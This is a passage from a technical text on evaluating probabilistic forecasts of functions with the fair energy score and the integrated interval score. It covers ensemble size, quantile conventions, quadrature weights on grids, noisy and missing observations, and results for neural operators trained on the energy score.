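Larger ensembles can have a similar problem. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, note that if every member but one equals the outcome, the fair CRPS does not depend on where the last member is. The same is true of the fair energy score. If the last member is at distance d from the outcome, it adds d/M to both the distance term and the spread term, so the two cancel. To address this, they use a weighted average of the fair and plain scores, with 95% of the weight on the fair one. The plain score penalises the distant member but introduces a small bias.

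Some fair scores can be negative, although the fair version of the usual energy score cannot. By the triangle inequality, the distance between two samples is at most the sum of their distances to the outcome, so no pair contributes a negative amount. This argument fails when the distances are raised to a power β above 1. For example, with β = 1.5, samples −1 and 1, and outcome 0, the distance term is 1 and the spread term is 2^1.5/2 = 1.41, so the score is −0.41. The fair variogram score can also be negative, because it uses squared distances. Negative values are valid contributions to an unbiased average, and replacing them with zero would reintroduce a bias.

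#### Members that depend on each other

The more serious failure occurs when the members are not independent draws. Suppose the truth is N(0, 1) and a forecaster issues two values, X and −X, with X drawn from that distribution. The members are 1.596 apart on average, whereas independent draws would be 1.128 apart. The expected fair CRPS is therefore 1.128 − 0.798 = 0.330, far below the true distribution's expected CRPS of 0.564.

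*Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* (Roberts, 2026) shows how ordinary statistical correction can create this problem. Roberts simulates ensembles that are already reliable, with an expected fair CRPS of 0.564. He adjusts each member using the ensemble mean, which makes the members depend on each other, and chooses the adjustment that minimises the expected fair CRPS. With three members, the score falls to 0.446, but the spread becomes about 2.4 times the typical error of the ensemble mean. With ten members, the score falls to 0.556 and the spread is 24% too large.

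Roberts found the same pattern in forecasts of weekly mean temperature that were corrected by a neural network that lets ensemble members exchange information. The corrected forecasts appeared significantly better than the originals for weeks 2 to 6 when both were scored with nine members, relative to the usual climate. They appeared worse with 100 members, although the larger ensemble was available for only 24 start dates, compared with 288 for the smaller one. A second network, which corrects each member separately, performed similarly at both ensemble sizes.

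Ferro shows that fair scores exist for some kinds of dependence but not others, and that each is fair only for the kind it was designed for. A score also stops being fair if the dependence is estimated from the ensemble being evaluated. *GenCast* (2023) evaluates a machine-learned weather model with the plain CRPS for a related reason. The model's forecasts start from a limited set of estimates of the current weather, which a larger ensemble would have to reuse, whereas the fair score treats every additional member as an independent draw.

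### Noise from sampling

For a fixed outcome, the variance of the fair energy score is approximately

(1/M) Var(‖X − y‖ − d(X)),

where d(x) is the average distance from the function x to a draw from the forecast. A sampled function therefore adds noise to the extent that its distance to the outcome differs from its typical distance to other samples. The standard error falls like 1/√M, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

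Kundu and Linero note that the sampling error falls like 1/√(MN) when the evaluator averages over N test functions and draws a new ensemble for each. The mean score also varies because the outcomes vary, and a larger ensemble does not reduce this variation. The table shows both sources of variation when function A is both the truth and the forecast.

| Samples per forecast | Standard error from sampling, one test function | Standard error of the mean over 100 test functions |
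|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.068 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.045 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.041 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.041 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.040 |

With ten samples, the score of a single function is very noisy relative to its expected value of 0.564. But for the mean over 100 functions, ten samples are almost as good as an unlimited number, and adding test functions helps much more than drawing more samples.

Comparing two forecasts on the same outcomes can require more samples. When A is true and the scores are exact, a single outcome is usually enough to tell A and B apart. With ten samples per forecast, the standard deviation of the score difference rises from 0.018 to about 0.21, and the evaluator needs about 25 outcomes for the mean difference to reach twice its standard error. With 100 samples per forecast, about three outcomes are enough.

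### Reducing the cost

The distance term requires M distances, and the spread term requires M(M−1)/2. For M = 1,000 samples on a grid of 10,000 points, the spread term requires 499,500 distances, which involve about 5 billion squared differences.

Instead of comparing every pair of samples, an evaluator can compare each sample with the next one, and the last with the first. This takes M distances, and the estimate is still unbiased because each pair consists of two independent draws. For function A, it raises the sampling variance by about 25% when M is large. Splitting the samples into M/2 separate pairs takes half as many distances but raises the variance by about 50%. When samples are quick to draw, it is often more efficient to draw more of them and make fewer comparisons per sample, but comparing every pair is worthwhile when each sample takes an hour to compute.

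For single numbers, sorting gives the full sum at almost no extra cost. With x₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍M₎ denoting the sorted values, the sum of the distances over all pairs is

Σᵢ (2i − M − 1) x₍ᵢ₎,

because x₍ᵢ₎ is the larger value in i − 1 pairs and the smaller value in M − i. For the values 1, 2 and 4 this gives −2 + 0 + 8 = 6, which matches 1 + 3 + 2. scoringrules lists several such formulas for the CRPS, whose cost grows like M log M instead of M².

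An evaluator can compute the integrated CRPS by sorting the sampled values at each grid point, but cannot directly use sorting for the L2 energy score because curves have no order. As shown earlier, the energy score is an average of CRPS values for random weighted sums of each function's coefficients, so the evaluator could sort those sums instead. Using only a limited number of sums adds further error.

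Kundu and Linero state that the computation for the exact score of a forest trained on N curves scales as N² per test curve. The distances between training curves do not depend on the test curve, so an evaluator with enough memory to store them can compute them once and change only the weights for each test curve.

### Quantiles from an ensemble

To compute the interval score from an ensemble, the evaluator sorts the M values at each grid point and reads off the two quantiles. If the outcome and the members are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and there are no ties, the outcome is equally likely to have any of the M + 1 possible ranks among them. It therefore falls below the k-th lowest member with probability k/(M + 1), and the interval from the k-th lowest to the k-th highest contains it with probability

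1 − 2k/(M + 1).

The range of 19 members (k = 1) contains the outcome with probability 1 − 2/20 = 90%, whatever the shape of the distribution. The range of 10 members contains it only 82% of the time, so no pair of them forms a 90% interval. A 95% interval requires at least 39 members, and a 99% interval at least 199.

For other ensemble sizes, the desired quantile usually falls between two members, and conventions differ on where to place it. The table gives three common rules for the τ quantile and the position of the 5% quantile under each.

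| Position in the sorted list | 20 members | 100 members |
|---|---|---|
| τ(M + 1) | 1.05 | 5.05 |
| τM + ½ | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| τ(M − 1) + 1 | 1.95 | 5.95 |

A position of 1.05 is 5% of the way from the lowest member to the second lowest. The last rule is the default in R and in Python's NumPy library. With 20 members, it puts the lower bound almost at the second-lowest member. Its nominal 90% interval is therefore only slightly wider than the interval from the second-lowest to the second-highest member, which contains the outcome only 81% of the time. The middle rule corresponds to Bröcker's levels, (i − ½)/M.

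### The effect on the interval score

Sampling error moves the bounds away from the true quantiles, which raises the expected score because the true quantiles minimise it. The next table gives expected scores for 90% intervals when the truth and the forecast are both N(0, 1). The exact quantiles have an expected score of 4.13.

| Members | Interval | Coverage | Expected interval score | Increase |
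|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Lowest to highest | 81.8% | 4.98 | 21% |
| 20 | Lowest to highest | 90.5% | 4.60 | 12% |
| 20 | 2nd lowest to 2nd highest | 81.0% | 4.72 | 14% |
| 100 | 5th lowest to 5th highest | 90.1% | 4.22 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 6th lowest to 6th highest | 88.1% | 4.22 | 2.4% |

The range of 20 members has almost exactly the right coverage, but its expected score is 12% too high. Coverage is an average over ensembles, so intervals that are too narrow for some ensembles and too wide for others can have the right coverage without having good bounds. The exact bounds of a normal distribution with a spread about 26% too small would score equally badly. With 100 members, the sampling error is small and the choice of convention hardly affects the score.

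A finer grid does not reduce this error, because the expected score is too high at every grid point and integrating over the domain preserves the increase. The increase is the same for functions A and B, although the error in the bounds is constant across cells for A and differs from cell to cell for B.

For large M, the relative increase for a correct normal forecast is approximately

α(1 − α/2)/(4Mφ(z)²),

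where φ is the standard normal density and z is the 1 − α/2 quantile. This is about 0.9/M for a 50% interval, 2.2/M for a 90% interval and 12/M for a 99% interval. Unlike the bias of the plain energy score, it has no simple correction that works for every distribution, because the increase depends on the forecast's density near each quantile and also on the true density there, which the evaluator does not know.

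### Alternatives to sample quantiles

Fitting a distribution uses all the members to determine each bound. If the forecast is normal, setting the bounds at the sample mean plus or minus 1.645 sample standard deviations raises the expected 90% interval score by a fraction of about 1.2/M for M members, or about 6% for 20 members. This is roughly half the increase from using sample quantiles.

If the distribution has another shape, the fit introduces an error that remains however large the ensemble is. Suppose the amount of rain on a wet day follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 mm. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives a 90% interval from −0.64 to 2.64 mm, while the true 5% and 95% quantiles are 0.05 and 3.00 mm. The fitted interval's expected score is 4.71, which is 19% higher than the true interval's 3.97. Fitting a normal distribution to the logarithm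 or another transformation of the values may help, but the evaluator is then partly scoring their own choice of distribution. Ferro makes the same point about any method that converts an ensemble into a distribution before scoring it.

An evaluator can share information between grid points by pooling the members from neighbouring points before computing quantiles, or by smoothing the estimated bounds along the domain. This helps less when values at neighbouring points are strongly dependent. Pooling five cells turns 20 members into 100 independent values for function B, but for function A it only repeats the same 20 values five times, which adds no information. Pooling also blurs the bounds wherever the true quantiles change quickly, such as along a coastline.

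A model can also predict the quantiles directly by minimising the pinball loss at the required levels. This removes the sampling error from the evaluation, but not the model's own errors. The model must also keep the lower bound below the upper one. The energy score still requires sampled functions.

### Choosing the number of samples

The two scores need different ensemble sizes. For the fair energy score, M can be small if there are many test functions, and recent studies use modest values. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, compare global weather models using 8-member ensembles. Kundu and Linero draw 10 curves per forecast, and *Geometry-Aware Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Operator Learning* draws 50 samples. Brolly (2026), in *Stochasticity and probabilistic trajectory scoring are essential for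 data-driven closures*, uses 20 simulations of a turbulent flow for each 30-day window in a century of test data. This gives roughly 1,200 windows, so the sampling noise in the mean score should be small.

These sizes may be too small to detect subtle errors in dependence. In the earlier example of paired cells, an evaluator with 50 samples per forecast would need about 1,000 test functions for the mean score difference to reach twice its standard error. An evaluator can check whether the sizes are adequate by repeating the evaluation with new samples. If the difference between two methods changes by about as much as the difference itself, the evaluator needs more samples or more test functions.

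The highest level determines the ensemble size needed for the interval score. The last column of the next table comes from the large-M formula for a normal distribution.

| Interval | Fewest members whose range has the stated coverage | Members needed to keep the expected increase below about 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 50 |
| 90% | 19 | 110 |
| 95% | 39 | 180 |
| 99% | 199 | 600 |

An evaluator who reports both scores from one ensemble should therefore have at least 100 members for 90% intervals, even though 10 or 20 might be enough for the energy score. If producing that many is impractical, 50% or 80% intervals are a safer choice than 95% ones. The evaluator should also state M, the energy score estimator and the quantile convention, and use the same ones for every forecast. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell whether a 5% improvement comes from a better forecast or from replacing the plain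 energy score of 20 samples with the fair one. *STIPP* (2026), which corrects weather forecasts over the French Alps, gives the fair formula it uses for the energy score.

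## Approximation on a grid

Even with unlimited samples, an evaluator knows each function only at finitely many points, so the integrals in both scores have to become weighted sums. For grid points x₁, …, x_G with quadrature weights w₁, …, w_G, the integrated interval score and the L2 norm become

IIS ≈ Σ_g w_g IS(l_g, u_g; y_g) and ‖f‖ ≈ √(Σ_g w_g f_g²),

where the subscript g marks the value at x_g. Each weight is the share of the domain that the point represents. If the weights sum to 1, both scores stay in the units of the outcome. Lang and colleagues use one set of weights for both purposes, averaging pointwise scores over the globe and computing the norm in the energy score.

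### Weights for common grids

If a domain has n equal cells with one value at the centre of each, every weight is 1/n. If an even grid includes both ends of the domain, the trapezoidal rule gives the two end points half the weight of the others. For example, with 25 hourly readings from midnight to midnight, the first and last each represent only half an hour, so they get weight 1/48 and the others get 1/24.

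A plain mean of evenly spaced values gives the end values too much weight. The average of x² from 0 to 1 is 0.3333, but the plain mean of 64 evenly spaced values, ends included, is 0.3360, and with 128 values it is 0.3346. The trapezoidal rule gives 0.3334 with 64 values. *QuadNorm* (2026) finds that such shifts make neural operators less accurate when they are trained on a 64×64 grid and tested on a 128×128 one, because some of their layers normalise by plain grid means. It replaces those means with weighted ones.

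On an uneven grid in one dimension, a point's weight is half the distance between its two neighbours, divided by the length of the domain. With readings at 6 am, 9 am and noon, the 9 am reading represents three hours. An end point represents half the distance to its only neighbour.

On a mesh with one value per cell, each value's weight is its cell's share of the total area or volume. If the values are at the corners of triangles, each corner's weight is a third of the combined area of the triangles that meet there. *DeepONet-accelerated Bayesian inversion for moving boundary problems* (2025) takes its weights from the finite-element method, which gives this rule for the simplest triangular elements. These weights add up to the size of the domain, so an evaluator would divide them by that size to make them sum to 1.

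A latitude-longitude grid has cells that shrink towards the poles. For a cell between latitudes θ_l and θ_u, the weight is proportional to

sin θ_u − sin θ_l.

*WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for global weather models, uses this formula, and so does *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) on a grid of 721 latitudes by 1,440 longitudes. Many evaluators use the cosine of the latitude instead. The two rules agree except at the poles, where the cosine is zero but the cell still has a small area.

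With equal weights, the regions beyond 60° north and south would make up a third of the average, although they cover 13% of the Earth's surface. *Interpretable Prototype-Conditioned Adaptation for Weather Forecasting* (2026) recomputes its errors with cosine weights to check whether this affects its results. Its method remains the best in 13 of 16 combinations of variable and error measure.

### A norm that grows with the grid

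The most common mistake is to compute the energy score with the plain Euclidean norm, √(Σ_g f_g²). On an even grid this is √G times the weighted norm, so the score depends on the number of grid points. The table shows the expected score when the forecast and the truth are both function A, which has the same random height everywhere and is now defined on a square domain.

| Grid | Plain Euclidean norm | Quadrature weights |
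|---|---|---|
| 64×64 | 36.1 | 0.564 |
| 128×128 | 72.2 | 0.564 |
| 256×256 | 144.4 | 0.564 |

Refining the grid from 64×64 to 128×128 doubles the score of an identical forecast. On a fixed, evenly spaced grid, every forecaster's score is multiplied by the same factor, so the ranking is unaffected. But scores from different grids are not comparable, and if the test functions have different numbers of points, those with more points get more weight in the average.

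*Geometry-Aware Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Operator Learning* uses the plain norm on meshes of 972 to 5,000 nodes. For air flow around wing sections, with 2,820 nodes, the paper's method has an energy score of 0.45 and an average CRPS of 0.0040. Dividing the energy score by √2820 gives 0.0085, which is much closer to the CRPS. All test functions within a benchmark have the same number of nodes, so omitting this division does not change the benchmark's rankings.

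Comparing the energy score with the average CRPS is a quick way to find such problems, because both are in the units of the outcome and usually have similar sizes. For a forecast of a single function, the energy score is the root mean square error and the average CRPS is the mean absolute error. The mean absolute error can't be the larger of the two if both use the same weights, summing to 1. For deterministic models, Bülte and colleagues report an energy score of 0.0972 and a CRPS of 0.0783 for flow through a porous material on a 128×128 grid, which is plausible. For temperature over Europe, they report 0.0250 and 0.0267. Here the CRPS is larger, so the two scores can't have been computed in the same units with the same weights summing to 1.

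### Uneven grids and the interval score

If the evaluator computes the integrated interval score as a plain mean over an uneven grid, the parts of the domain with more points get more weight. This mistake is harder to notice because the score does not grow with the number of points.

Suppose a station records the temperature every 10 minutes during the day and every hour at night, giving 72 daytime and 12 night-time readings. Day and night are equally long, but the daytime readings get 86% of the weight in a plain mean. Two forecasters have the following interval scores.

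| Forecaster | Day | Night | Plain mean of readings | Weighted by duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 20 | 11.4 | 15 |
| Second | 12 | 14 | 12.3 | 13 |

The first forecaster scores better with the plain mean, and the second scores better with the duration weights. Both versions are proper because the schedule of readings is fixed in advance. But the plain mean's weighting depends on the recording equipment and probably not on anything users care about.

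The problem is worse on an adaptive mesh, where the solver adds nodes wherever the solution is steep. A plain mean over nodes then weights each region according to the outcome, which generally makes the score improper, as shown earlier. Quadrature weights largely solve this, because regions of equal size get the same total weight however many cells they contain. In the wing-section benchmark, the mesh is built around the wing, not the solution, so the plain mean is still proper, but it gives more weight to regions with denser nodes.

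### How quickly the error falls

*Principled Approaches for Extending Neural Architectures to Function Spaces for Operator Learning* (2025) describes several families of quadrature rules, whose errors depend on how regular the integrand is. Let h be the spacing of an even grid on a domain of length 1.

| Integrand | Error of the trapezoidal rule | Effect of halving h |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Proportional to h² | Error falls to a quarter |
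| Continuous, with a few kinks | At most proportional to h² | Error falls to about a quarter |
| Path of a Brownian motion | Typically 0.29h | Error halves |
| One jump of size 1 | Up to h/2 | Largest possible error halves |

For example, if a forecast's error rises steadily from 0 to 1 °C during the day, its L2 norm is 0.5774. The trapezoidal rule gives 0.5788 with 11 points and 0.5777 with 21. Halving the spacing takes four times as many points in two dimensions and eight times as many in three.

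Higher-order rules such as Simpson's have errors proportional to h⁴ for smooth integrands. They could help with the energy score if all the functions are smooth, but much less with the interval score. Even if the bounds and the outcome are smooth, the interval score has a kink wherever the outcome crosses a bound, because the penalty starts there. If the slope changes by s at a kink between two grid points, this causes an error of up to sh²/8 in the trapezoidal rule, and the error of Simpson's rule at a kink is also proportional to h².

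Suppose the temperature rises through the upper bound of a 90% interval at 1 °C per hour. The slope of the score changes by 20 at the crossing, so the day's average score could be wrong by up to 0.10 °C with hourly readings, or 0.003 °C with readings every 10 minutes. For a 99% interval, the penalty factor is 200 and both errors are ten times as large. Coverage is more sensitive to the grid because it jumps from 1 to 0 at the crossing, so its error is proportional to the grid spacing h.

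These errors partly cancel over many test functions, because the crossings occur at different places. The expected interval score at each point changes smoothly along the domain if the bounds and the pointwise distributions do. For function B, whose cells are independent, the correct 90% band has an expected score of 4.13 no matter how few cells the evaluator uses.

The energy score does not have this advantage, because it takes a square root after averaging over the domain. If B has 100 cells and the evaluator uses only 10 of them, the expected energy score of the correct forecast falls from 0.705 to 0.690. With one cell it is 0.564, which equals the expected CRPS. A coarse grid therefore tends to make the energy score too low for a correct forecast of a rough function.

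Choosing points at random has the same effect. *DeepONet-accelerated Bayesian inversion for moving boundary problems* subsamples points in space and time during training to save computation. Random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of its squared-error loss, but would give a biased estimate of the energy score. The sampling error is proportional to 1/√G in any dimension. The error of a regular grid is proportional to G^(−2/d) for smooth functions in d dimensions, so it shrinks no faster than the sampling error when d = 4, as in a problem with three space dimensions and time.

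More seriously, some high-order rules have negative weights. One example is the nine-point Newton–Cotes rule, which integrates a polynomial through evenly spaced points. With such a rule, a forecaster could lower the interval score without limit by widening the interval at a point with negative weight. The trapezoidal rule, cell areas and Gauss quadrature all have positive weights.

### What the discretised scores assess

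With positive weights, the discretised energy score is strictly proper for the joint distribution of the G grid values. The weighted norm comes from an inner product on lists of G numbers, so the earlier proof applies. The expected discretised interval score is lowest when the bounds are correct quantiles at every grid point.

Neither score constrains the forecast between grid points. If the readings are hourly, a forecaster could add a wave with an amplitude of 50 °C that passes through zero at every full hour, and both scores would stay the same. This matters for short events, such as a ten-minute gust or a narrow band of rain.

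A finer grid would reveal the wave. Millard and colleagues treat the weighted norm as a Riemann sum and prove that it converges to the continuous L2 norm as the largest cell shrinks. Their result gives no error bound for any particular grid, and it requires weights that match the cells at each resolution. *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (2025) warns that inconsistent weights can bias the training of a neural operator and prevent it from converging to the right function.

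To compare models with different resolutions, an evaluator can average all forecasts and outcomes over the cells of a common coarse grid. *WeatherBench 2* uses 1.5° cells so that coarser models are not penalised for their resolution. Averaging changes the quantity being forecast. If we average B over groups of four cells, the expected energy score of the correct forecast falls from about 0.71 to 0.35, because averaging removes most of the variation. For A it remains 0.564. *WeatherBench 2* reports that scores can differ significantly between resolutions, although the relative differences between models are consistent. It adds that finer models may still be more accurate, because they can resolve small-scale details.

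### Noisy readings

Instruments record the function plus measurement error. If the true temperature has distribution N(0, 1) and the error has standard deviation 0.5, the readings have standard deviation 1.12. A forecaster who states N(0, 1) for the true temperature is right, but only 86% of the readings fall in the 90% interval. The forecaster could improve the expected score by stating a spread 12% too large. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) notes that noise in the observations generally favours more dispersed forecasts.

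The solution is to add the noise to the forecast before scoring it. With an ensemble, the evaluator draws a separate random error from the instrument's error distribution for each value of each sampled function and adds it to that value. If the instrument's errors at different grid points are independent, the added errors must be too, so shifting a whole curve by a single random error would be wrong. If the noise is Gaussian, different forecasts remain different after it is added, so the energy score remains strictly proper. A forecaster who submits only bounds must give them for the noisy reading, because two quantiles are not enough to calculate the effect of the noise.

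*Properization* (2018) examines an earlier attempt to correct the CRPS for noise. The corrected score's expected value is the expected CRPS against noisy outcomes, minus a constant that depends only on the noise. The constant does not change which forecast is best, so the best forecast is still the distribution of the noisy readings, and the score is improper for forecasts of the true values. Adding the noise to the forecast makes the score proper.

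Noise also raises the best attainable score. In the temperature example, the expected 90% interval score of a correct forecast rises from 4.13 to 4.61. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* therefore cautions that even a proper score can rank forecasts wrongly if the observations used to test them have different amounts of noise. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) credits Ferro (2017) with a similar finding, that noisy observations can make score values misleading.

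Another option is to smooth the readings first. Franco-Villoria and Ignaccolo fit splines to daily temperature and pollution data and treat the fitted curves as the observed functions. The fit removes some noise but can also remove real variation. A forecast of the unsmoothed function would then seem too rough. To avoid this, the evaluator can add noise to each sampled function and smooth the result in the same way as the readings. The scores then assess forecasts of the smoothed curve.

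### Missing points

If some readings are missing, the evaluator can score only the observed points and rescale their weights to sum to 1. The score then approximates an integral over only the observed part of the domain. Alternatively, the evaluator can add a missing point's weight to its neighbours, which approximates the original integral if the function varies slowly across the gap. In either case, the evaluator should score every forecaster on the same points.

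Both methods can fail if the outcome affects which readings are missing, because the weights then depend on the outcome. In the earlier example, the true 90% interval for the noon temperature is 15.1 to 24.9 °C. If the thermometer stops working above 25 °C, the best interval for the recorded temperatures is 15.0 to 23.9 °C, so the forecaster can expect a better score by reporting limits that are too low.

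A similar problem arises in *WeatherBench 2*, which scores some variables on surfaces of constant air pressure. In mountainous regions such a surface can be below the ground, and the dataset's interpolated values there have no physical meaning. Whether a point is below ground depends on the day's weather, so excluding points according to the actual forecast or outcome could reward biased predictions. *WeatherBench 2* instead multiplies each point's weight by the fraction of time the point is normally above ground at that time of year.

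### Derivatives on a grid

A Sobolev norm also requires derivatives, which the evaluator usually estimates from differences between neighbouring values. *Derivative-Informed Fourier Neural Operator* (2025) shows that common finite-difference formulas are equivalent to using the simplest finite elements.

Estimating slopes from differences magnifies noise. If independent errors have standard deviation τ, the estimated slope (y_{g+1} − y_g)/h has an error with standard deviation √2 τ/h. For a thermometer with τ = 0.1 °C, this is 0.85 °C per hour with readings every 10 minutes and 8.5 °C per hour with readings every minute. The second value is far larger than most real rates of temperature change, so the finer grid makes the score less useful.

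Taking differences over a full hour would reduce the error to 0.14 °C per hour but hide faster changes. The evaluator must use the same step, whatever its length, for the outcome and the sampled functions, and must still add simulated noise to the samples.

### Computing both scores

The following procedure computes the fair energy score and the integrated interval score from M sampled functions.

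1. Before looking at the test outcomes, choose the grid, the norm, the interval level 1 − α, the rule for sample quantiles and the treatment of missing points.
2. Compute non-negative quadrature weights w_g and divide them by their sum. As a check, the constant function 1 should have norm 1.
3. Put the outcome y and the samples x₁, …, x_M on the same grid. If the outcome contains measurement error, add an independent draw of that error to each sampled function.
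4. At each grid point, sort the M sampled values and read off the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles, l_g and u_g.
5. Compute the interval score at each point and add up the results: IIS = Σ_g w_g IS(l_g, u_g; y_g).
6. Multiply every value of y and of the samples by √w_g. Ordinary Euclidean distances between the resulting lists are now weighted L2 distances.
7. Compute the distance aᵢ from each sample to the outcome and the distance bᵢⱼ between each pair of samples. The fair energy score is

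   ES = (1/M) Σᵢ aᵢ − (1/(M(M−1))) Σ_{i<j} bᵢⱼ.

8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 for each of the N test functions and average each score. To compare two forecasters, subtract their scores for each test function and compute the standard error of the mean difference.

For example, the earlier ensemble of three forecasts for morning and afternoon temperatures can be scored with weight ¼ on the morning and ¾ on the afternoon. The outcome is (12, 18) and the samples are (15, 21), (9, 15) and (16, 14). Their distances to the outcome are 3, 3 and 4, and the distances between them are 6, 6.08 and 3.61. The energy score is 10/3 − 15.69/6 = 0.72. The range of three samples is a 50% interval. It contains the outcome and is 7 °C wide at both times, so the integrated interval score is 7.

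Three kinds of error affect the average scores, and each needs its own check:

- *Ensemble error* comes from using only M samples. Besides repeating the evaluation with new samples, as suggested earlier, repeat it with half as many. A consistent change in the interval score suggests that the sample quantiles are still too inaccurate.
- *Grid error* comes from replacing integrals with sums. Recompute the scores from every second grid point, with new weights. If the error is proportional to h², the remaining error on the full grid is about a third of the change, and if it is proportional to h, it is about as large as the change. In the example of the steadily rising error, using 6 of the 11 points changes the norm from 0.5788 to 0.5831. A third of the difference is 0.0014, which matches the actual error. This check cannot detect features that fall between the points of the finest grid.
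- *Test-set error* comes from having only N outcomes. The standard error from step 8 measures it if the test functions are independent. For consecutive days, compute the standard error from averages over blocks of several days, because neighbouring days tend to have similar errors.

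## Results from model comparison and training

The energy score requires only samples, so a developer can also use it to train a network. For each training example, the network produces a few random functions, and the developer adjusts the network's weights to lower the average score against the known outcomes. Bülte and colleagues trained neural operators this way, relying on their theorem that the score is strictly proper on a Hilbert space.

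### Neural operators trained on the energy score

The probabilistic neural operator has two versions. The *dropout version* switches off random parts of the network each time it runs, so repeated runs give different functions. The *normal version* runs once, outputs a mean and a standard deviation at every point, then draws normally distributed values using them. Both used three samples per example in training and 100 in testing.

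The comparison included a deterministic network and two ways of adding uncertainty to a network trained without it. One applies dropout to a network trained only to minimise prediction error. The other, the Laplace approximation, puts a normal distribution around the trained weights of the last layer. The results are averages over ten training runs.

The first test problem was Darcy flow, the steady flow of a fluid through a porous material. The networks were trained on a 64×64 grid and made predictions on a 128×128 grid.

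| Method | L2 error of the mean | Energy score | CRPS | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout version | 0.077 | 0.057 | 0.046 | 98% | 0.37 |
| Normal version | 0.103 | 0.082 | 0.071 | 47% | 0.12 |
| Ordinary dropout | 0.100 | 0.083 | 0.067 | 52% | 0.12 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.099 | 0.077 | 0.062 | 98% | 0.57 |
| Deterministic | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.078 | – | – |

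The dropout version and the Laplace approximation have similar coverage, but the dropout version's intervals are 36% narrower and its energy score is 26% lower. Most of this advantage comes from its mean, which has a 22% lower error. Its mean is even more accurate than the deterministic network's prediction, although that network was trained to minimize this error.

The ratio of the energy score to the error of the mean is 74% for the dropout version and 78% for the Laplace approximation. For comparison, it is about 71% for a Gaussian forecast with the right mean and spread, as shown earlier.

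### A good energy score without dependence

The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation describes chaotic behaviour such as the flickering of a flame front. The networks received 20 time steps and predicted the next 20, so each outcome was a function of space and time.

| Method | L2 error of the mean | Energy score | CRPS | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout version | 0.879 | 0.620 | 0.550 | 76% |
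| Normal version | 0.864 | 0.608 | 0.474 | 94% |
| Ordinary dropout | 0.864 | 0.754 | 0.597 | 36% |
| Laplace approximation | 0.877 | 0.733 | 0.608 | 40% |
| Deterministic | 0.903 | 0.903 | 0.710 | – |

The normal version has the best energy score, but that score cannot show that its dependence between points is right. It outputs only a mean and a standard deviation at each point, with no correlations, so its samples are a mean function plus separate noise at each point, like function B. Real solutions of the equation are smooth.

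The energy score hardly penalises treating the points of the solution as independent. If the squared correlation between two points averages 0.01 over all pairs, the earlier approximation gives a penalty of about 0.1%. The normal version's score is 1.8% better than the dropout version's, close to the 1.7% difference in the errors of their means. Both versions have a ratio of 70%.

The CRPS shows a much larger difference between the two versions, 14%, and so does the coverage. A likely reason is that the energy score also depends little on *where* a forecast puts its spread. If a forecast has many independent sources of variation, mean function m and pointwise standard deviation σ(x), then

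ES(P, y) ≈ √(‖m − y‖² + V) − √(V/2), where V = ∫ σ(x)² dx.

This formula depends only on the total variance V. On the earlier map, the standard deviation of temperature is 1 °C over the sea and 5 °C over land. Suppose the map has many squares with independent temperatures, and a forecaster gives a standard deviation of 3.6 °C everywhere, which makes the total variance correct. This forecast and the correct one both have an expected energy score of about 2.55, but the uniform forecast's average CRPS is 13% higher and its 90% interval score is 42% higher.

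An extreme case occurred in the test on the shallow water equations, which describe a thin layer of fluid on a rotating sphere. For forecasts one hour ahead, the normal version's 95% intervals covered only 2.7% of the values and were less than a tenth as wide as the dropout version's. Yet its energy score was 0.274 and the error of its mean was 0.387, a ratio of 71%, which is about what a forecast with the right spread would have. Relative to the error of its mean, its CRPS was no better than the deterministic network's.

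These numbers are consistent if nearly all the predicted variance lies in a small part of the sphere. Going by the formula, about 50 independent points with large variance would be enough to give a ratio of 71%. Bülte and colleagues report that the predicted variance collapses to zero and suspect that the optimisation failed. The energy score depends only weakly on where the variance is located, which probably made the failure harder to correct. Adding the integrated CRPS to the training score would penalise the collapse directly, and the sum would still be strictly proper.

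### When the deterministic network wins

For shallow water forecasts ten hours ahead, the deterministic network had the best energy score.

| Method | L2 error of the mean | Energy score (standard deviation over ten runs) | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.92 | 0.92 (0.07) | – |
| Normal version | 1.18 | 0.95 (0.04) | 2% |
| Dropout version | 1.24 | 0.99 (0.05) | 49% |
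| Laplace approximation | 1.54 | 1.26 (0.33) | 58% |

Ordinary dropout became unstable, with an average score of 750,000. The deterministic network scored best because its prediction was more accurate, not because uncertainty was unhelpful. With the right total spread around its own mean, the dropout version would have scored about 0.88 and beaten the deterministic network. Given the variation between training runs, the deterministic network's lead is 2.6 standard errors over the dropout version but only 1.3 over the normal version.

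A deterministic solution can also score well at a long lead time without being realistic. Brolly proves that minimising squared error over long stretches of a chaotic system favours forecasts with little spread and a mean close to the long-run average. The Euclidean distance, which is the energy score of a single prediction, favours the same kind of forecast. Under the energy score of a full ensemble, the best long-range forecast is instead the system's long-run distribution.

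The networks in the table were trained on two consecutive forecast steps. When trained on single steps only, the dropout version had a mean ten-hour energy score of about 2,700 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8,000. One failed run among nine good ones would produce such a mean and standard deviation, so the median would have been more informative than the mean.

Temperature forecasts over Europe make it easier to compare the methods' uncertainty, because all five had nearly the same error in the mean (0.024 to 0.025). The dropout version had the best energy score, 0.0174, and its 95% intervals covered 86% of the values. Ordinary dropout scored 0.0202 and covered 45%. Coverage differed clearly between land and sea for ordinary dropout and the normal version, but hardly at all for the dropout version.

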